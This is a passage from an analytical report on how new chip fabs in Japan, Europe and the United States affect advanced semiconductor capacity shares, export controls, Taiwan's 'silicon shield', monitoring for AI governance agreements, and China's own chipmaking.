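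Rapidus plans to serve smaller customers with short production runs and fast delivery, rather than compete with TSMC on volume. Many fabs process wafers in batches for some steps, which is efficient but leaves wafers waiting for a batch to fill. Rapidus plans to process them one at a time, which should shorten the wait and give engineers data on each wafer. It also wants to connect design, wafer production and packaging closely (Li, 2026, *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy*).

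Rapidus may well find a market. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects TSMC to keep most of the market but says the remaining 20% includes many customers who can't get capacity there, because their orders are small or TSMC gives them low priority. His comments appear in 半导体行业观察's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), a Chinese version of Okasaka and Nussey's article. Because TSMC's advanced fabs are so full, a small customer might accept a higher price and a less proven process to get chips at all.

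Small orders may leave Rapidus's fab half empty. The company has estimated that it needs about ¥5 trillion to reach volume production, including about ¥3 trillion for production rather than development, and it has aimed for about 25,000 wafers a month. If it spread the ¥3 trillion over five years of full production, buildings and equipment would cost about $12,600 per wafer, before materials, power and wages. If orders filled only a third of the fab, that cost would rise to nearly $38,000, more than the roughly $30,000 TSMC reportedly charges for a finished 2nm wafer.

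Small runs also give engineers fewer wafers to learn from as they try to raise yields, though better data on each wafer could partly compensate. Kazuyoshi Saito, an analyst at Iwai Securities, points out in the same article that even Samsung, with decades of experience, has struggled to keep yields stable.

An executive at one potential Rapidus customer told reporters that the company already used TSMC and feared it could not return to TSMC if a move to Rapidus failed. A customer could avoid that risk by giving Rapidus a minor product first, but minor products won't pay for the fab. Rapidus therefore seems more likely to survive as a subsidised specialist than to become a commercial rival to TSMC this decade. Economy minister Ryosei Akazawa said in October that the government would support Rapidus until the company was financially viable, and Rapidus doesn't plan to list its shares until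 about March 2032.

### How the EU Chips Act works

The European Union (EU) also wants more chipmaking but has much less money of its own to spend on it. Its Chips Act took effect in September 2023 and aims to double the EU's share of world chip production by value to 20% by 2030. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presented it as a plan for €43 billion of public and private investment. Only about €3.3 billion of that comes from the EU budget, and it goes mostly to research, pilot production lines and shared design tools rather than commercial fabs.

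Varadarajan and colleagues list $47 billion "in grants" for the EU and $39 billion for the United States. The European figure is about €43 billion converted to dollars, so it seems to be the EU Chips Act's headline total, which includes private money. The American figure is a federal budget for chip plants, so the comparison makes European support look far larger than it is.

National governments have to fund most fab subsidies. EU law generally forbids them to subsidise companies in ways that distort competition, so the Commission must approve each large grant. The Chips Act made approval easier for a "first-of-a-kind" facility, one that offers something not yet present in Europe. The company has to show that it would not build without the money, and the grant may cover no more than the gap between the project's expected costs and returns. In exchange, the Commission can require the fab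 to prioritise European orders during a shortage.

The Commission can in effect permit or block a fab, but it can't pay for one. Large grants come from the governments that can afford them, and Germany has offered by far the largest. A fab counts as "first-of-a-kind" if Europe doesn't already have one like it, so it can qualify while making chips that Taiwan has produced for a decade.

### The auditors' projection

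The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, concluded in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) that the EU was very unlikely to reach its target of a 20% share of world chip production by 2030. In July 2024, the Commission itself forecast that the EU's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030. World production was growing so fast that the EU would have to roughly quadruple its capacity to reach the target.

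The auditors gave several reasons. The Commission controlled about €4.5 billion, or 5%, of the €86 billion they expected the Act to involve by 2030, and it had little power to coordinate how national governments spent theirs. The world's largest chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for investment in the three years from 2020 to 2023. Europe also had high energy costs, too few skilled workers and a dependence on imported raw materials. Because Europe had so few large projects, a single cancellation could upset the whole plan. Intel put its German site on hold two months after the Commission forecast 11.7%, so even that figure may be too high.

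The Commission replied that the Act had laid a foundation for later growth and encouraged more than €80 billion of investment, and it agreed to review the strategy. This defence is partly fair, because fabs take years to build and the Act was less than two years old. But the investment figure includes plans as well as money spent, and it doesn't rebut the objection that the 20% target was never realistic.

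The 20% target is also a poor guide to Europe's production of advanced logic because it covers all chips. Europe's largest chipmakers, such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics, mostly make chips for cars and industry on older nodes, so Europe could gain substantial market share without making any more wafers below 10nm.

In September 2025, all 27 member states called for a revised EU Chips Act, and the Commission put a successor, usually called Chips Act 2.0, on its programme for 2026. The first Act took 19 months from proposal to law. At that pace, a successor proposed in 2026 would come into force between late 2027 and mid-2028, too late to increase production much by 2030. It could add to capacity in 2032 only if companies had projects ready to start.

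### Dresden, Leixlip and Magdeburg

TSMC owns 70% of a joint venture in Dresden called ESMC, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. The fab will cost more than €10 billion, and the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for it in August 2024. It is designed for 40,000 wafers a month and should start production around the end of 2027. Like the first Kumamoto fab, it will use 28/22nm and 16/12nm processes. These suit its European owners but will not increase Europe's share of advanced logic.

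Intel's fab at Leixlip in Ireland adds to Europe's advanced chipmaking capacity. In 2023 it began volume production on Intel 4, an EUV lithography process that Intel previously called 7nm. It has since added Intel 3, an improved version. Intel decided to build the fab before the EU Chips Act existed.

Intel's Magdeburg project was to be much larger, with two fabs costing about €30 billion. Germany promised €9.9 billion in subsidies, about a third of the cost. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, as part of the spending cuts that followed its foundry losses. Even with the subsidy, Intel did not have the customers it needed.

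| Project | Node | Status in late 2026 | Advanced logic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | 28/22nm and 16/12nm | Producing | No |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | 3nm | Production due in 2028 | Yes |
| Rapidus, Chitose | 2nm | Pilot line running | Yes |
| TSMC Dresden | 28/22nm and 16/12nm | Production due around end of 2027 | No |
| Intel Leixlip | Intel 4 and Intel 3 | Producing | Yes |
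| Intel Magdeburg | Intel's newest processes | Cancelled | Would have been |

### Testing the 5% and the 6%

The forecasts are shares of world capacity, so testing them requires an estimate of the total. SEMI forecast in 2025 that capacity at 7nm and newer would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. If capacity kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 2.3 million in 2032. Japan's 5% would then be 115,000 wafers a month and Europe's 6% would be 138,000.

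Japan's known projects fall short of that. TSMC originally planned to make more than 100,000 wafers a month at its two Kumamoto fabs, including about 55,000 at the first, which leaves roughly 45,000 for the second. Adding 25,000 from Rapidus gives 70,000, or 3% of the world total in 2032. That estimate is high, because the switch to 3nm will probably reduce Kumamoto's output and Rapidus may not fill its fab. The same 70,000 would be 5% if world capacity stopped growing after 2028, but the industry doesn't expect that. Japan's share looks more likely to be 2% or 3%, mostly from TSMC.

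Europe's forecast has fared worse. Intel doesn't publish Leixlip's capacity, but if the fab could make 40,000 wafers a month, about the same as the Dresden fab, Europe would have less than 2% of the world total in 2032. Leixlip alone would have to be more than three times that size to give Europe 6%. No company appears to have announced an advanced logic fab to replace Magdeburg, and one announced in 2027 might not start production until 2032.

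## Whether new locations weaken Western-controlled chokepoints

TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto will add to Japan's share of advanced capacity, but TSMC is Taiwanese and will run the fab with machines from Dutch, American and Japanese suppliers. Japanese law will apply because the fab is in Japan, and American export law will apply to some of its chips because of the machines. Forecasts of each country's share show only where fabs are located, but a government that wants to deny another country advanced chips also needs to know who operates and equips each fab and which countries' laws apply.

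| Fab | Location | Operator | Equipment | Export law for its AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | Taiwan | TSMC | Dutch, American, Japanese | Taiwanese, and American through the foreign direct product rule |
| TSMC, Phoenix | United States | TSMC | The same | American |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | Japan | TSMC | The same | Japanese, and American through the same rule |
| Rapidus, Chitose | Japan | Rapidus | The same | Japanese, and American through the same rule |
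| Intel, Leixlip | Ireland | Intel | The same | Irish and EU, and American through the same rule |
| SMIC, Shanghai | Mainland China | SMIC | Older foreign machines, some Chinese | Chinese; American law is hard to enforce |

When TSMC builds in Arizona or Japan instead of Taiwan, the location and local law change, but the operator and equipment stay the same. At SMIC, China's largest foundry, the operator and the government are both outside Western control, and the equipment is slowly moving outside it too.

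### Which steps are dispersing

Production of EUV lithography machines is not dispersing. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, ASML has 87% of the market for lithography machines of all kinds and all of the market for EUV. SEMI reported that more than 80% of the value in ASML's machines comes from suppliers, most of them in Europe. A new fab in Arizona or Hokkaido still has to buy its EUV machines from ASML, and it will need ASML's spare parts and engineers for as long as it runs.

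Other equipment has more suppliers, but not many. Two American companies and one Japanese company have 70% to 80% of the market for machines that deposit films, and three American or Japanese companies have a similar share of the market for machines that remove material and clean wafers. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a fab needs a complete line of equipment, so one class of machine is of little use if another is unavailable.

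Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate chip design software. Chip designers work all over the world, about a fifth of them in India, but their software still comes from these three companies. In May 2025 the United States began requiring licences to sell the software to China. It dropped the requirement in July as part of a trade truce, even though the three companies still dominated the market.

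High-bandwidth memory, which AI accelerators need to move data quickly, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Varadarajan and colleagues expect the American share of DRAM capacity to rise from 3% to 9% by 2032, with most of the rest staying in South Korea. Some production is therefore moving, but the number of suppliers is not growing, and only Micron is American.

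Fabrication is dispersing much more by location than by ownership. According to Yole Group's *Semiconductor Foundry Landscape to Transform by 2030* (2025), American companies own about 20% of world foundry capacity, half of it abroad, while Southeast Asia has 6% of the capacity but no foundry companies. Yole gives Taiwan only 23%, so it seems to define foundry capacity broadly. Its totals therefore don't match those of other forecasters.

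Packaging is spreading to more new places than any other step. Varadarajan and colleagues expect Vietnam's share of all packaging and testing to grow from less than 1% to 9% by 2032. Most of that will be conventional packaging. Advanced packaging is moving to Arizona, but years after the new fabs.

### Where the suppliers' factories are

The Semiconductor Industry Association reported in October 2026 that US chipmakers buy 95% of their equipment and materials from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan, but that only 68% is made or assembled there. Liang and Wang (2026), in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*, put total purchases at about $27 billion a year, so at least $7 billion of goods come from these companies' factories outside those regions.

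A company's headquarters matter more for export controls, because a government can give orders to companies based in its territory, while the factory's location matters more in a war, an earthquake or a trade dispute with the host country. The 27-point gap is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States and its allies can withhold equipment from China, but it shows that a fab in Arizona would remain exposed to disruption in Asia.

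China's equipment imports show the same difference from the buyer's side. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion, according to index.vn's *China’s imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, which summarises Nikkei Asia. But the three largest American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, had nearly $19 billion in combined revenue from China in their 2025 financial years. That revenue includes services and parts, but the figures for direct imports still miss a lot of American equipment made in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. Each company gets more than 30% of its revenue from China, so it has a strong reason to oppose tighter controls.

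China has some leverage over the inputs too, because losing even a small part of what chipmakers buy can stop production if nobody else can supply it. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of US chipmakers' equipment and materials at just over 5%, but its share of the rare earths needed for chipmaking at about 90%.

### How American law applies to fabs abroad

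The United States can control chips leaving Arizona in the same way as any other American export. For fabs abroad it uses the foreign direct product rule. The rule has several versions, each covering different technologies, products and destinations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists in a table. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. For an AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, the advanced computing version works roughly like this:

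1. The chip has to have a link to American technology. It has one if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if the fab or a major machine in it is. Practically every advanced fab contains such machines.
2. The chip has to be of a controlled type, which for AI chips depends mainly on computing performance.
3. The destination has to be one the rule covers. For advanced AI chips, that is now the whole world.
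4. If the chip passes all three tests, American export regulations apply to it. The seller then checks whether this particular sale needs a licence, which depends on the country, the buyer and the use.

An American etching machine in a Taiwanese fab can bring a chip under American law even if no American company designed or bought the chip. Moving a fab from Taiwan to Japan therefore makes little difference to whether the law applies, as long as the new fab uses similar machines.

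The United States used a version of the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. In 2022 the United States extended that version to other Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. In December 2024 it introduced two more versions, which cover chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted companies (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). The equipment rules exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls, so American control over ASML's sales depends partly on the Dutch government's agreement.

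The rule was still in force in late 2026. A regulation that took effect on 19 November added to it and kept its worldwide scope for advanced AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Not every sale needs a licence, and the same regulation formally repealed the Biden administration's plan for worldwide licensing. It requires licences for China and other listed countries, and extends that requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sold there will end up in China.

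It also covers chips that never enter China. The seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo remote access to computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022.

A foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise in one of a few permitted ways. The most important change for foundries is that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removes some of these ways for designers in countries that need a licence. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) reports fears that this will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies, which had used a faster route for such orders. The presumption applies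 to chips made at 16/14nm and more advanced nodes, so it also covers some production at TSMC's first Kumamoto fab and its Dresden fab.

The United States can thus impose costs on Korean companies for work done in Korea. Those companies comply because they need American equipment, software and customers. If they could replace all three, the rule would be much harder to enforce.

### Concentration by region and by company

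A common measure of concentration is the sum of squared shares, which is 1 if one region has all the capacity and falls as capacity spreads out. Varadarajan and colleagues don't calculate it, but it can be calculated from their table. For logic below 10nm, the sum in 2022 was 0.69² + 0.31², or 0.57. Their forecast for 2032 gives 0.31, with "others" counted as one region. These sums are equivalent to capacity being split evenly among fewer than two regions in 2022 and just over three in 2032.

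Advanced chipmaking capacity would spread mostly among the United States and its partners. Mainland China's share would rise only from 0% to 2%.

Counting companies instead of regions gives a smaller change. If TSMC runs all of Taiwan's forecast capacity in 2032, half of America's and three-fifths of Japan's, it would have 64% of the world total, down from 69% in 2022. If Intel and Samsung run the rest of America's capacity and all of Europe's and Korea's, the sum of squared shares would be about 0.45. This split is a guess, and it may understate TSMC's share, because TSMC has enlarged its plans for Arizona while Intel has had delays in Ohio.

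### Blockade and the silicon shield

The main reason to think new locations preserve Western control is that the companies and equipment stay the same. Making chips in Arizona also gives the US government direct authority over production that it could previously influence only through the foreign direct product rule. New locations also matter because a chokepoint is of little use to the countries that control it if an enemy can destroy it.

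If world advanced capacity grows by 108% and the 2032 shares are right, the world could lose all of Taiwan's fabs that year and still have about 10% more advanced capacity than it had in 2022. A blockade in 2022 would have removed 69% of advanced capacity. The difference is large enough to matter, even though demand will be much higher by 2032, the American, Japanese and European forecasts look optimistic, and the surviving fabs would lose Taiwanese engineers, parts and packaging.

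The same change worries many people in Taiwan. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book for the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. An attack would cut China off from chips it needs and give the United States a strong economic reason to intervene. If American companies can get their chips from Arizona, the United States has less economic reason to intervene.

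Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection it gets from making chips that other countries need, probably won't weaken much this decade. TSMC makes its newest chips in Taiwan first, and losing 47% of advanced capacity would still be an economic disaster for the United States. American support for Taiwan is also decades older than TSMC's dominance. The shield is already somewhat weaker against China, because American controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips made in Taiwan. A blockade would therefore cut China off from fewer of those chips than it would have in 2019, though China would still lose access to many others.

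Taiwan has tried to keep the shield by limiting what TSMC may make abroad. In late 2025 officials described a rule called N-2, under which TSMC's overseas fabs must stay two generations behind its newest process at home, up from one generation previously. 3nm production in Arizona in 2027 would satisfy the new rule only if A16 counts as a separate generation from 2nm. In that case, 2nm production in Arizona in 2028 would also comply once TSMC starts making A14 chips in Taiwan.

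The rule would therefore change TSMC's present plans very little. It would mostly stop the United States from using tariffs or subsidies to close the remaining gap. This makes the newest node a chokepoint under Taiwanese rather than American control, and Taiwan has good reason to keep that control.

Other allies may gain leverage too. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will have a 2nm producer that doesn't depend on TSMC, and Japanese companies already supply many essential materials. Rapidus still uses IBM's technology and foreign machines, so it could not easily ignore American controls. But the Japanese government has spent more than ¥2 trillion on Rapidus, so it will care if those controls take away customers. If more countries produce advanced chips, the United States will have to persuade or pressure more governments to go along with its controls.

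### Monitoring more fabs

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a different reason to keep chipmaking concentrated. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they came to think it was too dangerous. The paper describes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain size, put large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only there.

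Such an agreement would be much easier to enforce if few factories could make the chips. Barnett therefore calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset" and wants export controls on equipment to keep it concentrated. According to the paper, tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold.

This argument applies only weakly to the fabs now going up. Outside Taiwan and Korea, the United States and its allies have built or planned advanced capacity at about seven main sites in the United States, Japan and Ireland. TSMC's ten planned Arizona wafer fabs are all at one of these sites. Four companies run the seven sites, and only Rapidus is new to advanced chipmaking. Inspectors could monitor a few more sites, especially since they could also count high-bandwidth memory at its three suppliers. At a minimum, Barnett recommends supplying equipment only to countries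 likely to accept verification, and Japan and Ireland probably qualify.

The United States is a greater concern, because an agreement would have to bind it too. Barnett expects any such agreement to depend on the United States and China, and both would have to accept intrusive inspections. Once the United States makes more of its own AI chips, it will depend less on foreign suppliers that might press it to comply. Fabs also last for decades, so a country's willingness to cooperate in 2026 is only a rough guide to its later policy.

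Having few sites does not guarantee good monitoring either. Before 2024, while TSMC was making nearly all its advanced chips in Taiwan, it unknowingly made large numbers of processors that ended up in Huawei's AI chips, through orders from another Chinese company. Better checks on customers would have helped more than fewer fabs. The presumption about data-centre chips was partly a response to this failure.

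### China's own capacity

Both cases assume that China can't make enough advanced chips itself. SMIC has made 7nm chips since at least 2022, and it made the processor for a Huawei phone in 2023. In late 2025 it was making chips with a denser process, roughly comparable with 5nm. It doesn't have EUV, so it uses older lithography machines to expose the same layer several times. The extra steps slow production and cause defects, which leave SMIC with fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC.

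The SIA and BCG forecast that China will have 2% of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2032 looks too low. If world capacity grows to 2.3 million wafers a month by then, as SEMI's growth rate implies, 2% would be 46,000 wafers a month. SMIC doesn't publish its advanced capacity, but analysts' estimates for the end of 2025 ranged from about 20,000 to 45,000. China may therefore already have had 2% to 5% of the world total, and would have to stop expanding soon to have only 2% in 2032.

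Even 5% of world capacity would be a small share, and low yields make China's share of working chips even smaller. But China doesn't need a large share to train powerful AI models. If Huawei got most of SMIC's advanced wafers, a few per cent of world capacity could supply several large data centres.

A Chinese EUV machine would weaken Western control far more than new fab locations would. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial chip production. China should be faster, because it knows that the method works and has hired former ASML engineers, but mass production before the early 2030s seems unlikely. If China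 succeeds, it will have fabs that Western governments can't control through the operator, the equipment or the law. New fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto have almost no effect on whether that happens.

China's chipmaking is growing fastest in older nodes. Varadarajan and colleagues expect its share of 10–22nm logic capacity to rise from 6% in 2022 to 19% in 2032, and its share of logic capacity at 28nm and older to rise from 33% to 37%. Yole expects China to have 30% of all foundry capacity in 2030, up from 21% in 2024. Foreign companies owned some of China's capacity in 2024.

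China also imported a record amount of chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), which attributes the demand to older nodes. Some of that equipment can also make 7nm chips, because SMIC's method relies on older lithography machines. AI servers also need many chips made on older nodes, for example to manage power. If Chinese fabs drive foreign producers of those chips out of business, China could delay new data centres in the United States even if it made no advanced processors.
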